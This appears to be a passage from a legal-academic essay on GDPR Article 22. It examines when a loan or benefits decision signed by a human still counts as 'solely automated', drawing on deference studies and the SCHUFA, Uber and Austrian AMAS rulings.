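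The ministry could learn more by having officers record their own estimate for a sample of cases before they see the score. It could also follow up the cases where officers raised the score. If those women suffered more harm than others who started with the same score, despite the extra protection, the officers had noticed something the formula didn't capture. If the women suffered less harm, the result would be ambiguous, because the protection might have worked or the officers might have been overcautious.

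Eticas also found that only 35% of the women knew their risk score. This may matter as much to them as the 95% figure, because those who didn't know their score could hardly tell an officer that it was too low.

### Doctors working without the software

The evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after,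 the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it.

The doctors had no machine output to defer to in those 648 procedures. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. This seems plausible, because doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and had almost 28 years of experience on average, are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

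However, the doctors were also much busier. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do most of their looking. Without those times, it is hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of a heavier workload.

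The results *with* the software give a further reason for doubt. Using it, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, less than the 28.4% they had found unaided before it arrived. Such software usually increases detection in trials, so if nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. The shortfall was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Budzyń and colleagues think instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

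A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their starting rate.

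The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the estimates range from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The fall in Poland was 31%, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, people pay less attention while they can count on help, but their attention recovers afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. A randomised trial that recorded withdrawal times would help to distinguish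 inattention from overwork.

Neither study shows what happens to people who learn the job with the software from their first day. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A clerk who joins the bank after it introduces the score may never have judged an application without it.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges are the main counterexample to the claim that people generally defer. When judges in Virginia sentence people for felonies, they receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will reoffend, along with a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response but also systematically departed from the recommendations. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those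 with lower scores received shorter ones, according to the summary of a lecture by Stevenson in Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

The judges' departures from the scores do not seem to have been improvements. Judges were told explicitly that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, but there was no net reduction. Stevenson and Doleac also detected no gain in public safety, and they attribute both failures to how judges used their discretion.

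They also take the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. For example, a judge might be lenient with a 19-year-old because she thinks young people are less to blame for their actions, even though they reoffend more often. If that is her reason, she has assessed the case, and data on reoffending can't show that she was wrong. But departures can also come from prejudice or habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what sentence the judge had in mind before she saw the score, and why she changed or kept it. They could also check whether her departures correlate with facts about the defendant that the algorithm leaves out.

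The judges' working conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the Polish counsellors. A sentencing judge hears from a defence lawyer, who has good reason to tell her what the score omits. She is used to giving reasons for a sentence whether or not she follows a recommendation, and she has no supervisor who will question her for departing from one. An earlier brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

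The second step of the argument from dignity, that people tend to defer to a machine's output when they have one in front of them, is therefore too broad. They tend to defer in offices that give them little time, little information and a reason to fear disagreeing. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it puts much of the responsibility on whoever runs the office.

### When nobody in the office can examine a case

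Suppose a bank clerk with plenty of time signs one refusal without reading it because he wants to go home. On the accounts of dignity that require a hearing or a responsible decision-maker, he wrongs that applicant. But if she complains, one of his colleagues can still open the file, call her and ask about the missed payments.

Suppose independent assessment at the bank has declined in all four ways. The clerks have two minutes per case, they get into trouble for overriding the score, the file contains only what went into the score, and nobody remembers how to judge a borrower without the score. The applicant complains, and a colleague looks at the same score and confirms the refusal. She has received human intervention of a sort, but nobody at the bank could have given her an independent assessment.

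This matters most for the view that the bank must not treat her as a mere object. On that view, the objection to an automatic refusal is weak only if staff can seriously review the case afterwards. If they can no longer examine any case, nothing she says makes a difference to either the refusal or the review, and the objection applies in full to every applicant the bank refuses.

On the responsibility-based account, the blame moves from the clerk to the managers who raised the target and stopped asking for letters. They may have done so years earlier, with no particular applicant in mind. The clerks in an office where independent assessment has declined may all be working as hard as anyone could ask. Disciplining one of them would achieve nothing, and reopening one refusal would help only if someone outside the office examined it.

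None of these field studies documents an office that has completely lost the ability to assess cases independently. Polish counsellors kept making their own judgments, though often out of sight. Flaszyńska reports that when profiling ended in June 2019, the law required job centres to fit each action plan to the person's needs and abilities, and the old questionnaire remained as an optional aid. The centres had used profiling for only five years by then, so many of their staff would have remembered working without it.

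## When is a decision with a human signature still automated?

The argument from dignity is mainly about people who defer to machines, but Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If "solely" means that no human was involved, the clerk's signature in version B of the loan example takes the refusal outside the article, even though he never opened the file. The bank could escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Article 22 would then not cover the behaviour the European Commission warned about in 1992, when it described decision-makers abdicating their responsibilities.

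On an even stricter reading, no decision results solely from automated processing, because people write every program. Bygrave considered this reading in 2000, when discussing "solely" in the 1995 directive, and rejected it because it would deprive the rule of any practical effect. A court that rejects both literal readings has to decide how much a human must do for a decision to fall outside the article.

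### Assessment, authority and time

Bygrave proposed a "relative notion" of "solely", under which a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises any real influence on its outcome. His example is a decision that an organisation formally ascribes to a person although nobody actively assessed the computer's result first. The person who assesses the result need not be the one who signs. If a supervisor had examined the application before it reached the clerk in version B, the decision would not be solely automated, even though the clerk signed it quickly.

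Assessing a case differs from influencing its result, however. The clerk in version C examines the file and agrees with the score, so the applicant gets the same refusal she would have got without him. If a reviewer had influence only when he changed the result, a careful reviewer of an accurate system would rarely have any. Another clerk might study every file but have to refuse everyone below the cut-off, so his assessment would have no effect. The most sensible version of Bygrave's test therefore requires that someone assessed the result and could have acted on a different conclusion.

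The EU's data protection authorities took a similar approach in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which they drafted in October of that year and revised in February 2018. The draft already asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. It also ruled out "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply a computer's profiles without actually influencing the result.

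The authorities kept all of this in the final version but changed what the reviewer has to look at. The draft referred to "all the available input and output data", and the final text refers to all the *relevant* data. The change seems to favour controllers, since a reviewer may skip irrelevant data, but it could also demand more of them. A clerk who checks the score against the data that went into it has looked at all the available input and output, but if the bank never asked for a hospital letter from the applicant, he has missed clearly relevant information. The authorities also give the example of a person who "takes account of other factors" before deciding, and a clerk whose file contains only the data used to calculate the score has no other factors to consider.

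The final version also advises controllers to record how much humans are involved and at what stage. They should do this in their data protection impact assessment, a risk study that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

In 2019 the political scientist Ben Wagner called the practice in version B "quasi-automation", meaning the use of people as little more than rubber stamps in an otherwise automated system. His examples included Facebook's content moderators and police officers who act on automated searches of airline passenger data. To tell quasi-automation from real human control, he looked at working conditions, such as how much time people have, how well qualified they are, and whether they can get the information they need. Someone could apply these criteria without knowing what any particular clerk was thinking. They fit the evidence from Poland's job centres, where counsellors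 had the authority to change a profile but had about five minutes for each interview.

In a 2024 article on migration and asylum, the legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto argued that dividing decisions into automated and human ones misses most real systems, because these assist officials instead of replacing them. She proposed classifying systems by what they contribute to a decision, to help lawyers see which fundamental rights are at stake. Germany's asylum office, for example, uses software to estimate where a person comes from based on a recording of their speech. An official decides on the claim, but the software has produced evidence. The applicant then mainly needs a fair chance to challenge that evidence, whether or not the official thought carefully about it.

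The loan applicant could say the same about her score in version C, where it is evidence against her. Palmiotto's approach would give her grounds for complaint even though a human made the decision. It can't fully replace the two-way division, because a court applying Article 22 still has to decide whether the article covers her case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach and looked at the score instead of the person who receives it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors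 it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. It dealt with "solely" in one sentence, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", so the CJEU held that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. It concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates such a score, if a third party "draws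 strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The CJEU treated an earlier step, in which no human was involved, as the decision. It therefore did not have to say how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

The CJEU did so mainly to close a gap. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, and the lender generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The court also referred to the risks of error and discrimination mentioned in recital 71, but not to dignity or the tendency of bank staff to trust scores.

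### How strongly is "strongly"?

In the English version of the judgment, the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the score plays "a determining role". These sound like different tests, because a factor can have a strong influence without determining the outcome. The language of the case was German, and that text uses *maßgeblich* in both places, which is closer to "decisively". English readers may therefore think the threshold is lower than the court intended.

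The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often the bank refuses people with poor scores, not how often it follows the score overall. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them have a poor score. The bank refuses 196 of these. It also refuses 160 of the other 800 for reasons of its own, perhaps because they have just lost their jobs. The bank follows the score in 196 + 640 = 836 cases, or 83.6%, so it doesn't appear to follow the score blindly. But what matters to an applicant with a poor score is that the bank refuses 98% of people like her. A bank can therefore exercise a lot of judgment about people with good scores and still treat a poor score as final.

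A harder problem is that two banks can refuse applicants with very poor scores equally often for different reasons. Clerks at one may sign without reading, while clerks at the other read every file and find that 98 out of 100 such applicants really are bad risks. "Draws strongly" covers both banks if it refers only to how often refusal follows a poor score. If it refers to how much weight clerks give the score, it may cover only the first bank, but applying that test requires finding out how the clerks reason.

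The CJEU was also dealing with two separate companies, and it stressed the danger of a gap where "three stakeholders are involved". In the loan example, the bank calculates the score itself and cannot claim not to know how its own software works, so part of the court's reasoning does not apply. It would be odd, though, if a bank could avoid Article 22 by buying the agency's software and running it in-house.

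Finally, if the score is the decision, it is unclear who should review it. The safeguards in Article 22 then apply to the credit agency, SCHUFA, as the controller, so the applicant could ask someone there to intervene. That person might correct a wrong entry, but cannot grant the loan and has probably never seen the application. This matters a good deal if dignity requires the person responsible for a refusal to answer to the applicant for it, though it matters little if the aim is only accurate scores.

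The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised the practice and contained adequate safeguards, so the judgment did not settle whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully.

### The drivers and the team in Kraków

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a human review was real. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software signalled possible fraud. When the drivers asked for information about the automated decisions, Uber replied that people had made them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that one or more members of a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case. The court found that Uber had not shown the human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures showing how these investigations had turned out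 for drivers whose accounts Uber had first blocked temporarily.

Fountain Court Chambers, the London chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, points out that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of the human review. The appeal court held that Uber had failed to prove that its reviewers in Kraków thought before signing. That is much easier to establish than that they signed without thinking, which the court did not find. If the bank in version B claims that its clerk considered the application, a court following this approach can ask the bank for proof, and the applicant does not have to show what the clerk did in those few seconds.

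BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests, but that the evidence was insufficient in a fourth driver's case. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that would explain the decisions.

On the same day, the court ruled on requests by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator notes that they wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" and to learn how Ola allocated journeys. Across the linked cases, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores. Companies rarely have a person sign off on a ride assignment, so symbolic human review is more likely to become an issue when a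 driver loses his account.

### Austria's employment service

The Austrian litigation shows how much the choice of test matters, because the same court approved the same system twice, the second time under a stricter test. Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm, AMAS, that estimated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education, health and previous career. It sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances, and the group affected what support they could get. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and had the final say. The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020.

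The authority accepted that advisers made the final decision under internal guidelines. It objected that these guidelines gave jobseekers no enforceable rights, and that an adviser might still rely on the algorithm alone in an individual case. It also argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the computed value routinely. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that misuse of the system by advisers would be a separate issue.

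The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, waited for the SCHUFA judgment and, two weeks after it appeared, quashed the lower court's ruling. It reasoned that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, because the lender in the German case had also had the final say. Training and instructions might justify the conclusion that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on the algorithm, but did not rule out that it was *decisive*. The court sent the case back because nobody had established which other factors the advisers considered, and to what extent.

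This extends SCHUFA in the loan applicant's favour. The employment service owned AMAS and employed the advisers, so the court applied the test within a single organisation. The court also made the weight of other factors the question to investigate, which suggests that a high rate of agreement would not be enough by itself.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again found no breach of Article 22. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the safeguards that persuaded the court. Advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances. They were trained to recognise what the algorithm left out, such as debts, housing problems and motivation, and they could see an explanation of each result. They were authorised and obliged to depart from the result when their own assessment differed, and the software could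 not overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored the corrections so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the algorithm's results.

Austria's system encouraged corrections, while Poland's discouraged them. But Polish counsellors could also change profiles, and they hardly ever did. The Austrian court found "no indications" that advisers would disregard the clear guidelines and treat the algorithm as decisive. The authority had submitted expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and much of the experimental research supports them. Good instructions are some evidence of how people will behave, but records of what they did would be better evidence.

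Such records may no longer exist. The service tested AMAS in a pilot before the ban, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all AMAS data, presumably including any record of the advisers' corrections. The project is over, even though the service won in court. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) is therefore misleading where it describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use.

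### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the conditions for automated decisions and treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

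This puts into statute what the European guidelines only recommend, so a British bank could not defend version B by appealing to the literal meaning of "solely". The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers can issue regulations specifying cases that do or do not count. They could use this power to exclude reviews that last only a few seconds, or to declare that a trained employee's signature always suffices, which would bring back something like the literal reading.

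The reference to profiling presumably means that the more a refusal depends on a score, the more closely a court should look at what the human added. That is useful in version B, but in version C it could count against the clerk, because he may have read the whole file and still given the score most of the weight.

The British regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, is more specific. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available input data, as well as additional factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible use of agreement rates. A high rate gives the regulator a reason to ask for proof of assessment, which a conscientious office should be able to provide, but it does not prove deference.

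### Three refusals, six tests

The table shows whether the loan refusal would count as solely automated under each test. For SCHUFA, it assumes that the test also applies to a score the bank calculates itself, as the Austrian courts accepted for the employment service.

| Test | A: software refuses | B: clerk signs unread | C: clerk examines the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Yes | No | No |
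| Bygrave: did anyone actively assess the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU guidelines of 2018 | Yes | Yes | No, if he considers all the relevant data |
| SCHUFA: does the bank draw strongly on the score? | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if a low score nearly always means refusal |
| Austrian ruling of 2025 | Yes | Depends on the bank's rules and controls | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably not |

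Every test gives a clear answer for version A. In version B, only the literal reading clearly exempts the bank, and the Austrian ruling leaves some doubt because the court relied so heavily on how the service had organised the review. If the bank has excellent guidelines, trains its clerks well, and occasionally checks their work, a court that looks mainly at these arrangements might approve them without noticing that this clerk ignored them all. Under SCHUFA, a court could make the opposite error. If a clerk examines his files thoroughly but his colleagues never do, the bank's overall record would make his decisions look automated too.

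The other tests can give different results when version C changes slightly. If the clerk reads the file but it contains only the data behind the score, he has actively assessed the result. That may satisfy Bygrave's test but probably not the guidelines, because he has no other factors to consider. If he reads everything and disagrees with the score but needs a manager's permission to grant the loan, he lacks the authority the guidelines require, unless the manager also looks at the case.

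The applicant in version C may be worse off in law than the others, even though a person has assessed her case. If Article 22 does not apply, she has no right under it to give her view or contest the refusal, and the special rules for automated decisions do not require the bank to explain the logic of its score. None of these tests requires the clerk to contact her, so he can take the decision outside Article 22 by thinking carefully about her file without ever asking about the missed payments. The tests are therefore closer to the view that dignity requires responsible judgment than to the view that it requires a hearing.

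A broad reading of SCHUFA would also cover version C and restore those rights, but it would weaken the bank's incentive to employ careful clerks. If a thorough review and a two-second signature have the same legal consequences, the bank may as well save the clerk's salary and try to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Austrian high court avoided this problem in 2023 by examining what else the reviewer considered and how much it counted. This is probably the best available reading of SCHUFA, though it also requires the most evidence.

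### How could the applicant prove it?

The applicant receives the same letter in all three versions, and the bank holds most of the evidence about what the clerk did. The law partly compensates for this by requiring controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. Uber lost because it could not demonstrate that its review was real. But the bank has to prove its case only once a regulator or court examines the matter, and the applicant needs some grounds for a complaint before that.

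Her most obvious tool is the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. But she has this right only if the decision was automated, which is what she is trying to find out. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed this difficulty in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the credit agency for information. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal, finding that such scores were generally a decisive factor in how the agency's customers dealt with people. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the right depends on a concrete decision about the person, and nobody had established that the company had refused this man anything, or that a refusal had rested on his score.

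The loan applicant is in a stronger position because she has a letter refusing her a specific loan, though she still has to connect the letter with the score. If an online shop silently withholds the option of paying by invoice, the customer may not even know that there was a decision.

She may also not know which company to pursue. She could complain about both, as a client of the privacy organisation noyb did in August 2024 in a case before Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). His complaint named a credit agency and an energy supplier so that neither could simply refer him to the other.

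The ordinary right of access to personal data does not depend on Article 22 and may produce better evidence. She can ask the bank for a copy of her data, including any notes about her application. In June 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people are also entitled to learn when and for what purposes staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. If the log shows that the software produced the score at 10:14, that the bank issued the refusal at 10:15, and that nobody opened the file in between, she has good evidence of rubber-stamping. A log that shows the file open for ten minutes is weaker evidence that the clerk assessed the application, since the clerk may not have been reading it.

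She can also test the review. If she writes to the bank about her stay in hospital and encloses a letter from her doctor, a clerk who reads her letter should respond to what it says. A reply that repeats the standard wording suggests that nobody read it. Such a reply is better evidence about the later review than about the original refusal, but a bank that ignores a doctor's letter will struggle to persuade anyone that its staff look for such facts unprompted.

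The strongest evidence usually comes from other people's cases. If one clerk signed 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, he spent an average of at most 96 seconds on each. The applicant has no right under the GDPR to see other customers' files, so a regulator or court would have to obtain the figures, or a group of applicants would have to pool their own. Even then, the figures could not rule out that the clerk spent half an hour on her file. The SCHUFA test has the advantage that evidence that poor scores almost always lead to refusal can show the score's role without anyone having to establish what a particular clerk was thinking.

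In February 2025 the CJEU limited companies' common defence that their methods are secret. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling helps someone who has already shown that the decision was automated, and it lets a judge examine material that the applicant might never see.

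Even a favourable judgment may not produce the evidence promptly. Six months after the drivers' victory in Amsterdam, a court there found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain its decisions. It imposed penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

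## If dignity is at stake, why does the law allow exceptions?

Article 22(2) allows a bank to refuse a loan solely by automated means if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. These exceptions are odd if such a refusal violates human dignity, because lawyers usually treat dignity as something nobody can waive. The EU's Charter calls dignity inviolable and makes no exception for people who agree to its violation.

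In 1991 a French town banned a nightclub event in which customers threw a man with dwarfism onto a mattress. He had agreed to take part, earned his living from it, and opposed the ban. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban because the event violated human dignity, even though he had consented. If a refusal by software were the same kind of violation, a person's consent could not make it lawful.

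Three claims therefore seem to conflict:

- A solely automated refusal violates the applicant's dignity.
- Nobody can waive dignity or trade it away.
- Consent, a contract or a statute can make such a refusal lawful.

Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the refusal does not violate her dignity as long as she can have it reviewed. They can also say that the rule protects her choice, including the choice to agree to an automated decision. Or they can concede that Article 22 rests on something other than dignity.

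### Do the safeguards preserve dignity?

If the bank relies on consent or a contract, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the refusal. The software's refusal is then only one stage of a longer process, and the chance to contest it may be enough to respect her dignity, as with an automatic speeding fine.

Bygrave's reading of the 1995 directive supports this reply. The directive suggested letting people put their point of view as one safeguard for automated contract decisions. Bygrave presumed that those responsible for the decision had to take this view into account, and that the person had to be able to express it before any final decision. The refusal would then be provisional until someone at the bank had read about the applicant's stay in hospital. The GDPR, however, gives her a right to contest "the decision", which suggests that the bank has already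 made it.

The safeguards help only those who use them. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 people and 30 ask for a review. The other 970 get no human assessment. Some won't mind, but others may not know they can object, or may assume it is pointless. If dignity entitles everyone to an assessment, it is hard to see why only those who ask should get one.

The reply is also a poor fit for the exception for decisions authorised by law, since a legislature may choose safeguards that don't include human intervention. If a later review is enough to preserve dignity, it should also be enough outside the exceptions. The law could then allow every automated decision that comes with a right of review, and Article 22(1) would be unnecessary.

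### Does the rule protect a choice?

Perhaps Article 22 gives the applicant a say in who judges her. She might prefer the software because she thinks the clerk would hold her accent against her. Requiring a human assessment to protect her dignity would then overrule her, much as the French court overruled the man in the nightclub.

This explains the consent exception well, provided the applicant has a real choice. In 1992 the European Commission refused to add such an exception because job-seekers and employers are not on equal terms. The GDPR now has one, but it requires consent to be explicit and freely given. If the bank lends only to people who accept automated refusals, the applicant can only choose between an automated decision and no loan. To give her a free choice, the bank would also have to offer a decision by a clerk on comparable terms.

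Individual choice doesn't explain the exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by statute. A person who applies for a loan hasn't chosen how the bank will assess her, and whether automation is necessary for the contract depends largely on how the bank organises its business. When a statute authorises automated decisions, the legislature makes the choice instead of the applicant.

### Is dignity the ground of the rule at all?

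The exceptions make most sense if dignity is not at stake. Consent, contract and legal authority are also among the GDPR's ordinary grounds for processing personal data, and the drafters may have reused them. They left out one important ground, the organisation's own legitimate interests, so Article 22 looks like a stricter version of the general rules and can be explained without a theory of dignity.

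A rule can serve an absolute value without being absolute itself. A suspect's right to a lawyer, for example, helps prevent ill-treatment in custody. European law lets the police question suspects without a lawyer in some emergencies, but never permits ill-treatment. Article 22 could protect dignity in the same indirect way. A solely automated refusal would create a *risk* that the bank treats the applicant as a mere object, and the law could accept this risk where there are good reasons and adequate safeguards.

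This is probably the best way to reconcile the exceptions with dignity, but it weakens the argument's fourth step from the claim that withholding an assessment violates dignity to the claim that it only endangers dignity. It also makes the contract exception look badly designed. Exceptions to a rule that guards against a risk should cover cases where the risk is small, but this one covers loans, jobs and insurance, where people have a lot to lose and the other side usually sets the terms.

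### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke?

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) prohibits solely automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. The difference matters when none of the exceptions applies. Under a prohibition, a regulator can fine a bank for its first automatic refusal, even if the refusal harmed nobody. If the article only gives people a right to object, the bank breaks the law only when it ignores an objection.

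Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, reviewed the arguments and defended the minority view that the article creates a right. All the language versions they examined use the word "right", and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects. The GDPR also requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". Thouvenin and colleagues think this requirement would be pointless if the law forbade those decisions. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the article describes automated decisions in paragraph 1. The reference may only identify the decisions that a bank has to disclose when an exception permits them.

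The consent exception supports reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, as Thouvenin and colleagues concede. If the article only gave people a right to object, it would need no exception for consent, because anyone happy with an automated decision could choose not to object. The EU's data protection authorities made this argument in their 2018 guidelines. They added that the GDPR has a separate article on the right to object, with an explicit duty to inform people of that right, and that Article 22 contains no equivalent duty.

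Both sides also appeal to the EU's 2016 directive on police data, which tells member states to *prohibit* such decisions unless a law authorises them. Those who read the GDPR as a prohibition want the two laws to match. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that the drafters evidently knew how to write a prohibition and chose different words for the GDPR.

Their main argument concerns the AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. Because the Act would permit almost all AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, they thought it would be incoherent for the GDPR to prohibit automated decisions in general. This is not convincing, because a law about which cars manufacturers may sell does not settle who may drive them, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 leaves the GDPR's rules in place.

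They doubt that the object formula, the ban on treating people as mere objects, can justify the article. People still plan automated systems and approve the rules those systems apply, and a human decision-maker can also treat someone as an object. If the article's purpose is nevertheless to protect dignity, they argue that this favours reading it as a right, because people who know that a machine would decide about them and can choose a human instead are acting as subjects.

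Thouvenin and colleagues find that a prohibition serves the other possible purposes no better:

- Machines already decide better than people in many cases, so the law should improve bad systems and not forbid all of them.
- Discrimination law covers unfair decisions by people and machines alike.
- Rules on transparency make sense only if the law allows the decisions that controllers have to explain.

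When discussing the quality of decisions, they cite the Commission's 1992 warning that a computer's result looks objective, and treat it as a fear of bad decisions. But the Commission also feared that decision-makers would abdicate their responsibilities, which they can do with an excellent machine too, perhaps more easily. The argument from choice also has a gap. It assumes that people know about the choice and act on it, but the 970 applicants who never asked for a review did not all choose the software.

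Objecting might not achieve much, either. Bygrave thought that someone who successfully invoked the 1995 right could demand only that the controller critically review the criteria behind the decision, not that it change them or add others. An applicant could therefore object, and the bank could review its cut-off, find it sensible and refuse her again.

Courts have interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts did so before the CJEU ruled on it, though Thouvenin and colleagues note that they did not explain why. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that the article lays down a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke individually. It pointed out that paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions only in the listed cases. The judgment settles in practice whether the article is a prohibition, but the court did not base its answer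 on dignity.

Neither a prohibition nor a right fits dignity perfectly. If dignity is a status that others must respect whatever the applicant does, a prohibition suits it, because the bank then has a duty even to people who never complain. But the more seriously one takes the prohibition, the stranger it is that a contract can lift it. If dignity consists in deciding for oneself, a right suits it better. But the consent exception, the only one that depends on the person's own decision, then becomes superfluous.

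### Automatic approvals and "flesh and blood" refusals

The Commission's 1992 draft avoided some of these difficulties because it covered only decisions that went against the person. In comments that Bygrave quotes, the Commission accepted that lenders could approve loans based only on a score. If the score was negative, they had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing the final answer until they had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

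Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 700 score above the cut-off. Those 700 get their loans immediately, and the clerks spend all their time on the other 300. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to claim that an instant approval violates anyone's dignity, and the people with something to explain get human attention without asking for it.

The final directive dropped the word "adversely" from the rule but added an exception that allowed an automated decision about a contract, without any further safeguard, if the person's request had succeeded. The drafters seem to have assumed that people who get what they asked for have nothing to complain about. Bygrave called this fallacious. Someone hired solely because of a psychometric test might still find the test demeaning to her dignity, or the test might fail to reveal that she was qualified for a better job.

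These are different complaints. The woman who missed out on the better job received an unfavourable decision that looked favourable, and so does a borrower who gets a smaller loan from software than they should. A lawmaker could deal with both cases by comparing what people got with what they could have got.

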